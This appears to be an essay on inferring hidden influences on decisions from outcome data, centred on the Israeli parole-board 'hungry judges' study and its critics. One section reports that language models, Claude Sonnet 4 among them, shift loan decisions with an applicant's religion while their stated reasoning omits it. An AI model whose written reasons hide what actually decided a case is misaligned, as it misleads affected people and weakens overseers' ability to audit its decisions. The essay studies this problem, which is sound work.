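# Inferring hidden influences on a decision-maker from outcome data alone

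## What it takes to show a hidden influence

Courts, parole boards, banks and admissions offices usually give reasons for their decisions. AI systems built on language models can do the same work, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. An outsider who gathers enough of these decisions sometimes finds that they vary with something the reasons never mention, such as the hour of the hearing or the applicant's religion. In the best-known example, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that favourable rulings by Israeli parole boards became less common as a session went on and rose sharply again after the judge's food break. In a pattern like this, the factor may have influenced the decisions, or it may only have accompanied something else that did. The pattern may also come from the way someone compiled the record.

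*Outcome data* means the record of decisions and whatever someone noted about each case, but not how the decision-maker reached each decision. An *influence* is a factor that, if changed alone, would change at least some of the decisions. *Stated reasoning* means the reasons that accompany a decision, such as a judge's written grounds or a model's visible chain of thought. An influence is *hidden* when the stated reasoning does not cite it. It need not be improper, and nobody need be concealing it. Not every complaint about unequal outcomes concerns an influence. For example, *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) measures unjustified disparities whether or not the decision-maker considered group membership.

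### The argument in five premises

The route from a pattern in the record to a misleading set of reasons has five steps:

1. Recorded decisions vary with a factor F.
2. The variation does not come from other differences between the cases, or from how cases entered the record.
3. So changing F alone would change some decisions.
4. The stated reasons do not cite F.
5. The omission misleads a reader about what decided the case.

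Premise 3 follows from the first two, and premise 4 makes the influence hidden. Premise 5 is a further criticism of the reasons, not the decision, and it can be false even when the other four are true.

Showing premise 1 needs only a count of the outcomes, with enough cases that chance would rarely produce the same gap. Premise 2 is harder to show. The usual problem is a *confounder*, something that affects both the suspected factor and the decision, so that the two vary together without one causing the other. If prisoners with lawyers tend to get early slots, and judges tend to favour prisoners with lawyers, then early slots will have more favourable rulings even if the time of the hearing doesn't influence any judge.

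A *selection artefact* is a pattern caused by which cases enter the record, or where in it they fall, rather than by how they were decided. For example, a judge might grant 20 of every 100 requests in both the morning and the afternoon, while the registry loses half of the morning refusals. For every 100 morning hearings, the file would then hold 20 grants and 40 refusals. The recorded grant rate would be 33% in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, even though every ruling in the file is genuine and the time of day affected none of them.

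An analyst can sometimes infer an influence even from a selected sample. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) considers prosecutors deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. The police may have discriminated in choosing whom to arrest, and the files don't include anyone the police let go. The paper shows that an analyst can still estimate the effect of race on the charging decision itself, given comparable cases from each group and a record of the other factors in that decision. If the analyst's data lack something prosecutors use, such as a witness statement, the estimate is biased if that information also appears more often in one group's files.

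Adjusting for a variable that correlates with both the factor and the decision can create bias where there was none. For this reason, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, reject the older definition, which counts every such variable as a confounder. Suppose the length of a prisoner's visitor list depends on whether the family lives nearby and on the prisoner's conduct. Prisoners with family nearby also have a local lawyer, who arrives early and gets an early slot, and conduct also affects the ruling. The list's length then correlates with slot and ruling but affects neither. Among prisoners with equally long lists, those with distant families will tend to be better behaved, so an analyst who compares only these prisoners will find a link between late slots and good conduct that the adjustment itself created.

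### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write Y(f) for the decision a case would receive if the factor F were set to f with everything else unchanged. Let F be 1 for an early slot and 0 for a late one, and count a grant as 1 and a refusal as 0. Each case then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), and the effect of the slot on that case is Y(1) − Y(0). If the judge heard a prisoner early, the record contains Y(1) but not Y(0), because the late hearing never took place. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers usually estimate the average effect over all cases, written E[Y(1) − Y(0)], instead of the effect on a single case.

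The record does not supply that average directly. It supplies the raw difference between early and late cases, which splits into two parts:

E[Y | F=1] − E[Y | F=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | F=1] + { E[Y(0) | F=1] − E[Y(0) | F=0] }

The first term on the right is the effect of an early slot on the cases that had one. The term in braces is the gap there would have been between the early and late cases if the judge had heard them all late. Holland derives the version in which the slot has the same effect on every case. If a lottery assigns the slots, the gap is zero apart from chance. If a clerk or the lawyers' arrival times assign them, someone has to argue that the gap is zero, or that it is zero among cases with similar recorded details.

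That argument is the *identifying assumption*, the claim, not testable from the records alone, that turns a measured association into a causal estimate. Its common form is "no unmeasured confounding". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, state it as the condition that, among cases with the same recorded characteristics L, the value of F is independent of the potential outcomes. If cases of every kind also had some chance of either slot, the average effect equals the difference between early and late rates within each kind of case, averaged over the kinds. VanderWeele and Shpitser conclude that for the most part nobody can test whether L contains everything it should without experimental data or strong further assumptions.

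The notation Y(f) also assumes that setting F to f means one definite thing. A late slot combines tiredness, hunger and the number of refusals the judge has already issued, and each would need a different experiment. Wang and colleagues list a second assumption, that the factor's value in one case does not affect the outcome of another. This is doubtful for hearing lists, because moving one prisoner into an early slot pushes another out.

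The difficulty is greater with race and religion. Holland argued that schooling can cause a student's test score but race or gender cannot, because a cause must be something that each unit could have been exposed to or not. Gaebler and colleagues address this by changing what the decision-maker perceives, for example by replacing "white" with "Black" in the incident report that a prosecutor reads. This works best when the decision-maker sees only a document, as is often the case for an AI system.

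### Two judges with the same record

Two hypothetical judges show why premise 2 matters. Each hears requests from 1,000 prisoners in early slots and 1,000 in late ones. Lawyers represent 90% of the early prisoners and 10% of the late ones. Judge A ignores the order and grants 35% of requests from represented prisoners and 15% from unrepresented ones, which works out to 33% of early requests and 17% of late ones. Judge B considers only the slot and grants the same 33% early and 17% late.

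In the early slots, Judge A grants 315 requests from 900 represented prisoners and 15 from 100 unrepresented ones, for a total of 330. In the late slots, 100 prisoners are represented and 900 are not, so the same two rates yield 35 and 135, for a total of 170. Judge B also grants 330 and 170. With only slots and rulings, the two judges' records look identical, each with a gap of 16 percentage points. The slot causes the whole gap for Judge B but none of it for Judge A, whose gap comes entirely from the difference in representation, which is the term in braces.

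One more column in the record, for whether the prisoner had a lawyer, separates them:

| Cases | Judge A grants | Judge B grants |
|---|---|---|
| Early, represented | 35% | 33% |
| Early, unrepresented | 15% | 33% |
| Late, represented | 35% | 17% |
| Late, unrepresented | 15% | 17% |

Among prisoners with the same representation status, the grant rates for early and late slots do not differ for Judge A and differ by 16 points for Judge B. The representation column helps only when combined with the slot. Judge B granted 31.4% of represented prisoners and 18.6% of unrepresented ones, so an analyst who sorted by representation alone could easily conclude that Judge B favours prisoners with lawyers.

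Judge C ignores slot and lawyer and considers whether the prisoner has a job waiting, granting 35% of requests from those who do and 15% from those who do not. If 90% of the early prisoners and 10% of the late ones have a job offer, with or without a lawyer, Judge C's rates are 33% in both early rows and 17% in both late rows, exactly the same as Judge B's. Recording job offers would distinguish the two judges, but another unrecorded variable could create the same ambiguity.

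Judge A's figures are also less conclusive than they look. Among prisoners of the same kind, rulings do not vary with the slot. That would happen if having a lawyer secured an early slot, but also if the slot determined who had a lawyer, say because the duty lawyers go home at noon. In the second case, moving a late prisoner to the morning would supply a lawyer and raise the chance of a grant, so the slot would be an influence even though Judge A never considers it. Both cases imply the same pattern of statistical independence, and Wang and colleagues note that such patterns in observational data cannot distinguish structures of this kind. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge of whether the lawyer or the slot came first.

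Even a correct average effect does not show which rulings the factor changed. Judge B's rates fit a court in which 16% of prisoners would have had a different ruling in the other slot, all of them better off early, and fit equally well one in which half would have, with 33% better off early and 17% better off late. The number of rulings that would flip depends on how Y(1) and Y(0) are paired within cases, which even a randomized experiment does not reveal. A nonzero average effect is enough for premise 3, but an average effect of zero does not refute it, because gains and losses may cancel out.

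### When the reasons are silent

Checking premise 4 against the stated reasons requires a rule for what counts as citing a factor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that make hiring, loan and admissions decisions, counts a factor as cited if the reasoning uses it as a justification or explicitly dismisses it. Merely repeating it from the application does not count. In the paper's leading example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rejects one loan application and approves another that differs only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Neither explanation cites religion. Both discuss the same debt-to-income ratio, which is an insurmountable concern in the rejection and a weakness outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

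One such pair proves little, since a model may answer differently on two runs of the same text. The finding rests on a consistent tilt over 2,500 applications. If the tilt is real, a reader of the rejection will think the ratio decided the case, even though an application with the same ratio was approved. Premise 5 is about this kind of omission. Arcuschin and colleagues add that such omissions weaken oversight whether or not the model is deliberately concealing anything. People can also leave out an influence in good faith. Danziger and colleagues surveyed 16 parole board members, and 15 saw no relation between case order and rulings.

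Judge A's written grounds may never mention lawyers, but that omission does not always mislead. If lawyers help by presenting evidence of rehabilitation, and the grounds cite that evidence, then representation works through reasons that Judge A does state, and the reader has lost little. If Judge A simply trusts prisoners who bring a lawyer, the omission hides what decided the case. Either way, clearing Judge A of the suspicion about case order does not vindicate the stated reasons, because the fuller record points to representation, which they may omit.

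### Hearing the case again

For a judge's past case, premise 3 always concerns a hearing that did not happen, and the judge cannot now hold it as if for the first time. According to Holland, one can try both values of a factor on the same unit if the response does not depend on when the trial takes place and the first trial does not affect the second. A light switch ordinarily meets both conditions, but a parole judge does not, because the judge remembers the prisoner and has heard other cases since.

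A language model is much more like the light switch. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) describes such models as stateless, meaning they keep no internal memory. If the provider has not altered or withdrawn the model, and the software around it stores nothing from earlier runs, an investigator can submit the same application a hundred times, then a hundred more with F changed, and compare the approval rates.

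A rerun does not exactly repeat the original run, because at each step a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one at random. Comparing rates over many runs therefore shows whether F shifts the decisions, but not whether the applicant whom the model refused last Tuesday would have been approved in that same run if F had been different. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bet that pays $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. Calling heads instead of tails does not change the chance of winning, but someone who called heads and lost would have won by calling tails.

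To answer the question about a particular run, Chatzi and colleagues control the random draws. They add a separate random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and pick the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's ordinary probabilities and lets the investigator change the text and replay the same random numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the technique to student writing, changing the target score in the prompt while keeping the random numbers fixed. The replayed text depends on the assumption that tokens are drawn this way, because other ways of drawing them would match the model's probabilities but give a different answer about what would have happened. Comparing rates over many runs does not require this assumption, and premise 3 requires only that comparison.

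## The Israeli parole study and the dispute over case order

Critics of the Israeli parole study mostly accept that favourable rulings became rarer as a session went on. But they doubt that prisoners heard late in a session had cases as good as those of prisoners heard early. Whether the cases were equally good depends on how the boards ordered them.

### What the researchers recorded

Danziger and colleagues collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges had 22.5 years of experience on average and sat on two parole boards, which served four major prisons and handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge. About 78% of the requests were for parole, and the rest were for changes to the terms of parole or imprisonment, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge ruled on 14 to 35 requests a day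 and spent about six minutes on each. The researchers excluded about five more cases a day in which the prosecutor and the defence had already reached an agreement, because the judges approved all of them.

Two food breaks, a late-morning snack and lunch, divided the day into three sessions. The sessions varied greatly in length, and a judge might stop for the snack after two cases or after 28. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65%, fell to nearly zero by the end of a session and returned to about 65% after the break. The near-zero rate depends on the longest sessions, since only they include cases that late in the order. According to the paper's supporting information, the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 when only the first 80% of cases in each session are counted.

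Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down, and that worn-down judges take the easier course of leaving the prisoner where he is. Refusing did seem easier, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long. But the researchers had no measure of the judges' mental state and could not separate the effects of food from those of rest or mood. Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, point out that the 2011 paper did not test this conjecture. According to Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, an earlier version of the 2019 paper reproduced the main pattern but found that a judge who had just granted parole was more likely to grant it again, which does not fit that paper's formal model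 of depletion. Premise 3 could still be true if the depletion theory is wrong, since case order could influence a judge by some other route, but it is false if late cases were simply weaker.

### The regression

To compare like with like, the researchers used logistic regression, which models the odds of a favourable ruling. If p is the probability of such a ruling, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model has this form:

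log[p/(1 − p)] = a constant for each judge + β × position + γ₁ × severity of crime + γ₂ × previous imprisonments + …

The separate constant for each judge, called a fixed effect, accounts for some judges being more generous than others. Without it, a strict judge who sat long sessions, and so made most of the late rulings, would make it look as if a late position hurt a prisoner's chances. The other columns, or covariates, were the severity of the crime on a seven-step scale, previous imprisonments, months served, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. Among the legal covariates, only previous imprisonments and the rehabilitation programme consistently affected the rulings.

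In the version that counts the rulings since the last break, β is −0.217, so each further case multiplies the odds by about 0.80. A prisoner with a 65% chance at the start of a session has odds of 1.86. An otherwise identical prisoner ten places later has odds of 0.21, or a chance of about 17.5%. Another version, which gives the first three places in each session their own coefficients, shows a less regular pattern than the famous graph. After allowing for a general decline through the day, the first prisoner after lunch had nearly 18 times the odds of those later in the same session, and the first after the snack had about three times the odds of those later in that session. The second prisoner after the snack had no clear advantage.

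The pattern remained when the researchers kept only parole requests and when they dropped each judge in turn. They also considered whether judges had a daily quota of grants in mind and refused everyone once they had filled it. If so, a judge who had already granted many requests that day should be less likely to grant the next one, and the regression showed the opposite. This counts against a quota, but the same result would appear if strong cases came in clusters or if the whole list was strong on some days.

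These analyses adjust only for the variables they include. The original models did not include whether the prisoner had a lawyer or how the prisoner had behaved in prison. Danziger and colleagues later agreed that conduct in prison is "unquestionably" important to the ruling.

### The case for an arbitrary order

The paper's identifying assumption is therefore that nothing relevant to the ruling determined the order of the cases. Danziger and colleagues first defended this assumption by describing how the breaks were timed. The judge chose when to stop without knowing the details of the next case, because a clerk supplied them only when the prisoner came in. The traits of the prisoner just heard did not predict a break. Judges were more likely to stop when they had granted a larger share of the day's requests, but that tendency would, if anything, make grants more common just before breaks.

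They reported that, with rare exceptions, a prisoner's place in the queue depended on when his attorney arrived. The attorneys waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings, and left by a different door, so they had little chance to learn that the first place after a break was a good one. When the researchers surveyed 23 attorneys, none named case order as a factor in rulings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the attorneys rated its influence at 2.8, and parole board members rated it at 2.0.

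These surveys make it unlikely that attorneys were competing for favourable places in the queue. But an order can favour some prisoners without anybody intending it. If organised attorneys both arrive early and prepare better cases, for example, prisoners heard early will do better. The attorney rule also does not explain where in the queue a prisoner without an attorney went.

The third defence was a balance check, a comparison of early and late cases on the traits in the file. For the first three and last three cases of each session, the averages were:

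| Trait | First three cases | Last three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation programme in place | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Months served | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| Previous imprisonments | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| Severity of crime (1 to 7) | 2.92 | 2.77 |

Only the difference in severity was larger than chance would usually produce. The early prisoners had committed slightly worse crimes, so this difference doesn't explain why they were granted parole more often. The researchers also calculated 20 correlations between these traits and various measures of position, and the strongest was −0.081.

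Without a lottery, the table shows only that early and late prisoners were alike in these four traits and in whatever goes closely with them. A lottery would also have made them alike on average in unrecorded traits, and the table would have been a check that it had worked. Unrecorded traits such as money or family may affect whether a prisoner has a lawyer, and they need not be related to the number of months served. The row for rehabilitation programmes could hardly have shown an imbalance, because 98.3% of all the prisoners had such a programme.

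### Prisoners without lawyers

Doubts about the case order began as soon as the study came out. In Scientific American's news report *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (April 2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski of Cornell Law School called the finding too neat to be plausible and suspected that the judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realizing it. Jonathan Levav, one of the study's authors, answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

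Later that year Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and examined 227 further decisions. They reported the results in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), a letter to the journal that had published the study. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) summarizes their findings. A board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break and moving on to the next. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each session. They made up about a third of all cases and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer.

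Together these two habits would produce the saw-tooth pattern in the record. A session opens with represented prisoners from one prison and closes with that prison's unrepresented ones. After the judge eats, the next session opens with represented prisoners from another prison. The success rate would therefore drop towards each break and jump after it even if eating had no effect on the judge's decisions. Within a single session, the drop would be abrupt. But because the sessions differed in length, it would come at a different place in each, and averaging over them would make it look gradual.

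Judge A in the previous section granted requests at these same two rates and ignored the slot. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late prisoner did, such a judge would produce a gap of only 20 percentage points. The grant rate in the graph falls by about 65 points, or about 45 excluding the last slots of the longest sessions, which contain few cases. Whether a prisoner had a lawyer therefore cannot explain the whole pattern by itself.

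Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also said that an attorney with several clients takes them one after another. They suspected, but did not measure, that attorneys present their best cases first, which would create a decline among represented prisoners too. They also proposed that the treatment of deferred cases made the decline look larger than it was.

### The reply

Danziger and colleagues replied in the same journal. They added legal representation to their data and reran all their regressions. Case order and the meal break still predicted the ruling in every one. Having a lawyer was associated with a better chance of release in every model, but the association was not always statistically significant. They also noted that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's dataset did not record case order, so the critics could not have run this test themselves.

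The point is fair. The letter gives a reason to expect that representation distorts the comparison, but does not show how much of the decline is left after adjusting for it. Unfortunately, the reply doesn't show this either, because, as Chatziathanasiou observes, it does not report whether the effect became smaller. The effect could have shrunk considerably and still been statistically significant. The original coefficient of −0.217 had a standard error of 0.023, which puts it more than nine standard errors from zero. If the adjustment had halved the coefficient and left the standard error unchanged, it would still be nearly five standard errors from zero, and "robust" would still be an accurate description.

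Adding a column also removes only the confounding that the column captures. Suppose a clerk records Judge A's cases and gets one lawyer entry in ten wrong, at random. Of the 1,000 early prisoners, 900 have lawyers, and the clerk marks 810 of them as represented, along with 10 who have no lawyer. The judge grants 285 of those 820 requests, or about 35%. Of the 1,000 late prisoners, the clerk marks 90 with lawyers and 90 without as represented, and the judge grants 45 of those 180 requests, or 25%. An analyst who compares only "represented" prisoners finds a gap of almost 10 points between early and late, and the gap among "unrepresented" prisoners is the same size. Both gaps would be zero if the record were perfect, and the gap would be 16 points without a lawyer column, so an error rate of 10% leaves more than half of the spurious effect in place.

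A yes-or-no variable for legal representation, even if accurate, does not distinguish an attorney who has spent a week on the file from one who met the client that morning. If better-prepared attorneys tend to arrive earlier, represented prisoners will do better early in the session, and controlling for representation will not remove that effect. Danziger and colleagues had listed the quality of the lawyer as a possible influence on rulings in their survey of board members, but their regressions included no measure of it.

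On the other points the reply is uneven. It is at its best on attorneys with several clients. The researchers found 39 occasions on which one attorney represented two prisoners on the same day and four on which one represented three. That comes to about 90 of the 1,112 rulings, so even if these attorneys always put their best client first, they could not have produced much of the decline. (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had counted more shared attorneys, but their count included the cases settled by agreement, which the study left out.)

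The researchers' answer about prisons is weaker. They knew which prison each prisoner came from on only five of the 50 days. On all five, prisoners from the same prison appeared both before and after a break. This is evidence against a strict rule of one prison per session, but it reveals little about the other 45 days, and a board that tried to finish a prison before eating would sometimes fail. The researchers also reply that nothing about a prisoner's prison predicts fewer favourable rulings. That may be true, but Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had not claimed otherwise. In their account, finishing a prison before the break matters because the unrepresented prisoners' turn then comes just before the meal.

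In one sentence, the reply argues that conduct in prison cannot explain the results because it does not determine case order. But conduct could still be a confounder if it is linked to something that does. If well-behaved prisoners more often find a lawyer to take their case, and lawyers get their clients heard earlier, then prisoners heard early will be better behaved on average.

### What to do with a deferral

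Danziger and colleagues classified every ruling as a grant or a rejection, and counted deferrals, which are decisions to postpone a case, as rejections. Rejections made up 64.2% of all rulings, and 48.4% of those rejections were deferrals. That works out to roughly 398 grants, 368 outright refusals and 346 deferrals. The success rate is 36% if deferrals count as rejections and 52% if they are excluded.

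The study counted deferrals as refusals. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that a deferral is not a refusal. By their figures, once deferrals are excluded, the success rate falls only from about 75% to about 42%. Grouping the two fits the theory that tired judges cling to the status quo, because a deferral left the prisoner's situation unchanged until a board reviewed the case, usually about a month later. The reply defends the coding on that ground while agreeing that deferrals and refusals are legally different.

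The same rulings can produce both the steep decline and the moderate one. For example, a judge might grant 65, refuse 22 and defer 13 of 100 requests heard at the start of sessions, and grant 21, refuse 29 and defer 50 of 100 heard at the end. The success rate falls from 65% to 21% if deferrals count as rejections, and from 75% to 42% if they are excluded. The first pair measures a prisoner's chance of having his request granted at the hearing, and the second measures that chance if the judge decides the case that day.

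Excluding deferrals can hide the influence of fatigue, so it is not necessarily the more cautious choice. If fatigue makes judges put off requests they would otherwise have decided, the deferrals are themselves an effect of fatigue. A tired judge who postponed half of the requests they would have granted and half of those they would have refused would have the same success rate among the remaining cases.

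If a judge defers a case because a document is missing or an official is absent, the deferral is not evidence of the judge's state of mind. Some postponements were certainly administrative. In later data from the same setting, Meier and colleagues set aside 779 of 2,360 cases because the board had postponed them for administrative reasons. The two-way coding does not distinguish deferrals caused by a judge's reluctance from those caused by an incomplete file. Separate curves for grants, refusals and deferrals would have shown which of them changed as the session went on. The reply reports that order and the meal break still mattered after deferrals were removed and representation was added to the analysis, but again it does not give the size of either effect.

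### Asking how the list was made

The most damaging objection to the study was that prisoners without lawyers were heard last, a fact learned through interviews. The dataset recorded the time and position of every ruling but not why a prisoner had that position, so further regression on the same columns could not have uncovered the pattern. After the interviews, it was clear that the dataset needed a column for legal representation, and the researchers added one within months.

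The interviews about case order conflicted, however. According to the original paper, attorneys took their turn as they arrived. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard heard that the boards went prison by prison, with unrepresented prisoners at the end. For their reply, Danziger and colleagues interviewed prison personnel again and heard that attorneys represented their clients on a first come, first served basis. More than a decade later, Meier and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, wrote that officials said the Israel Prison Service had set the order at random, although traffic and late vans from the prisons could change it.

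Some of these accounts can be partly reconciled. Lawyers might queue in order of arrival while prisoners without a lawyer wait until the queue is empty. A random list is harder to reconcile with the rest. It would not tend to put unrepresented prisoners late, yet in Meier and colleagues' data, prisoners further from the break were less likely to have a lawyer. This supports the letter on that point, although Meier and colleagues argue that lawyers do not explain the pattern. The clerk's original list for the day, with the lawyers' arrival times, would have been better evidence than anyone's recollection of the usual practice.

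The objections show that the study did not establish premise 2, but they do not justify Chatziathanasiou's conclusion that, on the evidence he discusses, there is no "hungry judge" effect. A judge can be influenced by the time since lunch even if late prisoners also have weaker cases, and the known gap between represented and unrepresented prisoners is too small to explain the whole decline. Part of the rest could come from an influence on the judges. It could also come from the timing of the breaks, since a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch would produce a similar decline without treating any prisoner differently.

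## How scheduling can imitate a change in judgement

Even if a clerk had drawn each day's list of prisoners by lot, so that strong cases were as likely to come late as early, favourable rulings could still have become rarer towards each break. The lottery would set the order of cases, but a prisoner's position within a session also depends on when the judge last stopped. If the judge's decision to stop is at all related to the next case, positions within a session are not random even though the list is. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to find out how large a decline this could produce.

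### A judge who watches the clock

The simulations depend on the difference in hearing times, which averaged 7.37 minutes for favourable rulings and 5.21 for unfavourable ones. Glöckner imagined a judge who decides every case on its merits and never gets hungry or tired. The judge allows an hour for each session and estimates the length of each case before calling it. If the next case seems likely to run past the hour, the judge takes the break and hears that case first afterwards. The judge needs to know only roughly how long a case will last, not how it will turn out. Because long cases more often end favourably, postponing them makes favourable rulings less common just before a break.

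Glöckner generated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of them favourable, as in the real record. Each case received a hearing time drawn from a bell curve around the average for its type. When 15 minutes of the session remain, nearly every case fits. When five minutes remain, only 12% of the favourable cases fit, against 46% of the unfavourable ones. For 1,000 prisoners who are next in line with five minutes left, that works out as follows:

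| Cases | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 360 | 640 | 36% |
| Heard before the break | 43 | 294 | 13% |
| Postponed until after the break | 317 | 346 | 48% |

The judge grants only 13% of the requests heard in those last five minutes. The other grants come after the break and raise the rate for the opening case to 48%. An observer who plots rulings by position would see approvals fall sharply before the meal and recover after it. Yet no prisoner would have received a different ruling at a different time. In potential-outcomes notation, Y(1) equals Y(0) in every case, so premise 1 is true and premise 3 is false.

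Adjusting for the severity of the crime or the prisoner's record would not remove this pattern, because even among prisoners with identical files, the judge would still hear the quick cases before the break and leave the slow ones until after it. An analyst could avoid the problem by comparing prisoners by their place on the day's list, which the lottery would have fixed, instead of their place since the last break. However, place on the list is a less precise measure of how long the judge had gone without food.

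### How much of the decline this explains

The 13% depends heavily on how much hearing times vary. Glöckner's bell curves have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, but the standard deviation of the real hearing times was about 5. With the real figures, 32% of favourable cases and 48% of unfavourable ones would fit into five minutes, and the favourable share of the cases heard would be 27% instead of 13%. When hearing times vary this much, many favourable cases are short and many unfavourable ones are long, so avoiding long cases lowers the favourable share less.

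Glöckner chose the smaller spread because a bell curve with the larger one would give many cases a negative length. He also ran the simulation using a skewed distribution with no negative values and a more realistic spread, and reported similar conclusions. But under that distribution the favourable share with five minutes left is 28%, and it cannot fall below about 25% however little time remains. Any lower value at a late position in the simulated curve is due to chance, because few sessions last that many cases. Glöckner notes that this makes his estimates for late positions unstable.

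Postponement does not fully explain the high rate of favourable rulings at the start of a session. The postponed case, which opens the next session, is the one that would have been under way when the hour ended. Favourable cases make up 36% of the list but 44% of the hearing time (0.36 × 7.37 = 2.65 minutes out of an average of 5.99), so a case under way at any given moment has about a 44% chance of being favourable. This figure depends only on the average times, not their spread. The simulated sessions begin at a similar rate, about 45%, but the real sessions began at about 65%. Postponement explains the high rate at the start of the day especially poorly, since a judge would rarely carry a case over to another day and another panel. Glöckner suggests that more attorneys may have been present for the first case of the day.

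A further difficulty for the clock-watching account is that the original regressions don't support it. Danziger and colleagues found that approvals fell with both the number of cases and the number of minutes since the break. When they put both measures into the same regression, only the number of cases mattered, and the estimate for minutes was close to zero. A judge who stops by the clock should produce the opposite result, because such a judge responds to the time left. Two prisoners called fifty minutes into a session should then have similar prospects whether they are sixth or twelfth in line. However, the two measures are hard to separate because their correlation is 0.72.

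The account also requires judges to foresee roughly how long a case will take, although they did not see its details in advance. Glöckner replies that rough cues would be enough, such as the thickness of the file or the presence of an attorney, and that staff might convey such cues unintentionally. He cites research on Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from its questioners. This is possible, but a judge with only rough cues would sort the cases less thoroughly than the simulated judge, who knows exactly how long each case will take.

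Glöckner estimates that time management could account for 15 to 45 percentage points of the recorded drop of 60 or more. The calculations above suggest that the upper end of that range is too high. Still, scheduling and the tendency for prisoners without lawyers to come last could together explain a considerable part of the decline. Meier and colleagues later tested several of Glöckner's predictions on new data from the same boards.

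### A judge with no foresight

At a reviewer's suggestion, Glöckner also simulated a judge who knows nothing about the next case. This judge keeps calling cases until the hour has passed, finishes the one under way and then takes the break. On its own, this rule creates no decline. Whether the judge hears a tenth case depends on how long the first nine took, which in a randomly ordered list is unrelated to the merits of the tenth.

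The decline came back when Glöckner added two features, one of which was a way of trimming the data. According to the original paper, its graph used only the first 95% of the data from each session, because few sessions reached the later positions. Glöckner took this to mean that the researchers had dropped the last 5% of the cases in every session. The last case is the one under way when time runs out, and, as before, such a case is favourable about 44% of the time. Deleting it therefore removes disproportionately many favourable rulings from late positions.

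The other feature was a weak correlation of 0.10 between each ruling and the next. A session with many cases usually has short ones, which are mostly refusals. If a refusal makes another refusal slightly more likely, for whatever reason, then late rulings will more often be refusals. With both features, approvals fell by roughly 15 percentage points, although the simulated judge was neither tired nor planning ahead.

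This version shows how a routine step in preparing a graph can create an apparent influence, but it is probably not what happened in the parole study. A typical session had about ten cases, so 5% of a session would be only half a case. The researchers may instead have pooled all the morning sessions, for example, and cut off the positions that few of them reached, which would not single out the last case of each session. The decline does not depend on the trimming. Daljord and colleagues plotted the original data for every position that had at least two cases. Their curve falls from about 60% to about zero within each session, and their regressions, which use all 1,112 rulings, also show the decline.

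### What the size of the drop implies

Another objection, which needs no information about how the boards worked, is that the drop is too large for hunger or fatigue to have caused it. When the rate of favourable rulings falls from 65% to 5%, the odds fall from 1.86 to 0.053, a ratio of about 35. Psychologists often express effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81 gives an approximate *d* of 1.96, more than twice the 0.8 that is conventionally considered large.

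Experiments on mental depletion have found nothing close to this. In the usual design, some participants do a task that demands self-control, others do an easier version, and then everyone does a second demanding task. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants and found an average effect of 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). Another replication, *A multilab replication of the ego depletion effect*, found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10 across 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants, who began with the Stroop task (naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour).

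Depletion might be stronger in court than in these experiments, because a judge's session can last for hours and the experiments last for minutes. But it would have to be about twenty times stronger than in the more favourable of the two replications. If one leaves out the last fifth of each session, the rate falls only from 65% to about 20%, and *d* is about 1.1 rather than 1.96, which is still far above the laboratory results.

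In *impossibly hungry judges*, Lakens (2017) argued that an effect of this size would be obvious without any research. The difference in height between Dutch men and women at the age of 21 is about 13 centimetres, which is also a *d* of about 2, and nobody needed a study to discover it. If hunger affected people's minds this strongly, he wrote, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45". Schools would stop teaching before lunch, surgeons would not operate, and driving at that hour would be illegal. In a large review of social psychology findings, he found few effects near this size, and most were close to tautologies, such as reliable rating scales giving reliable ratings. He added that people tend to feel sluggish after lunch, which is when the judges were supposedly at their best. He concluded that the finding should be dismissed unless someone can explain how so large an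 effect is possible.

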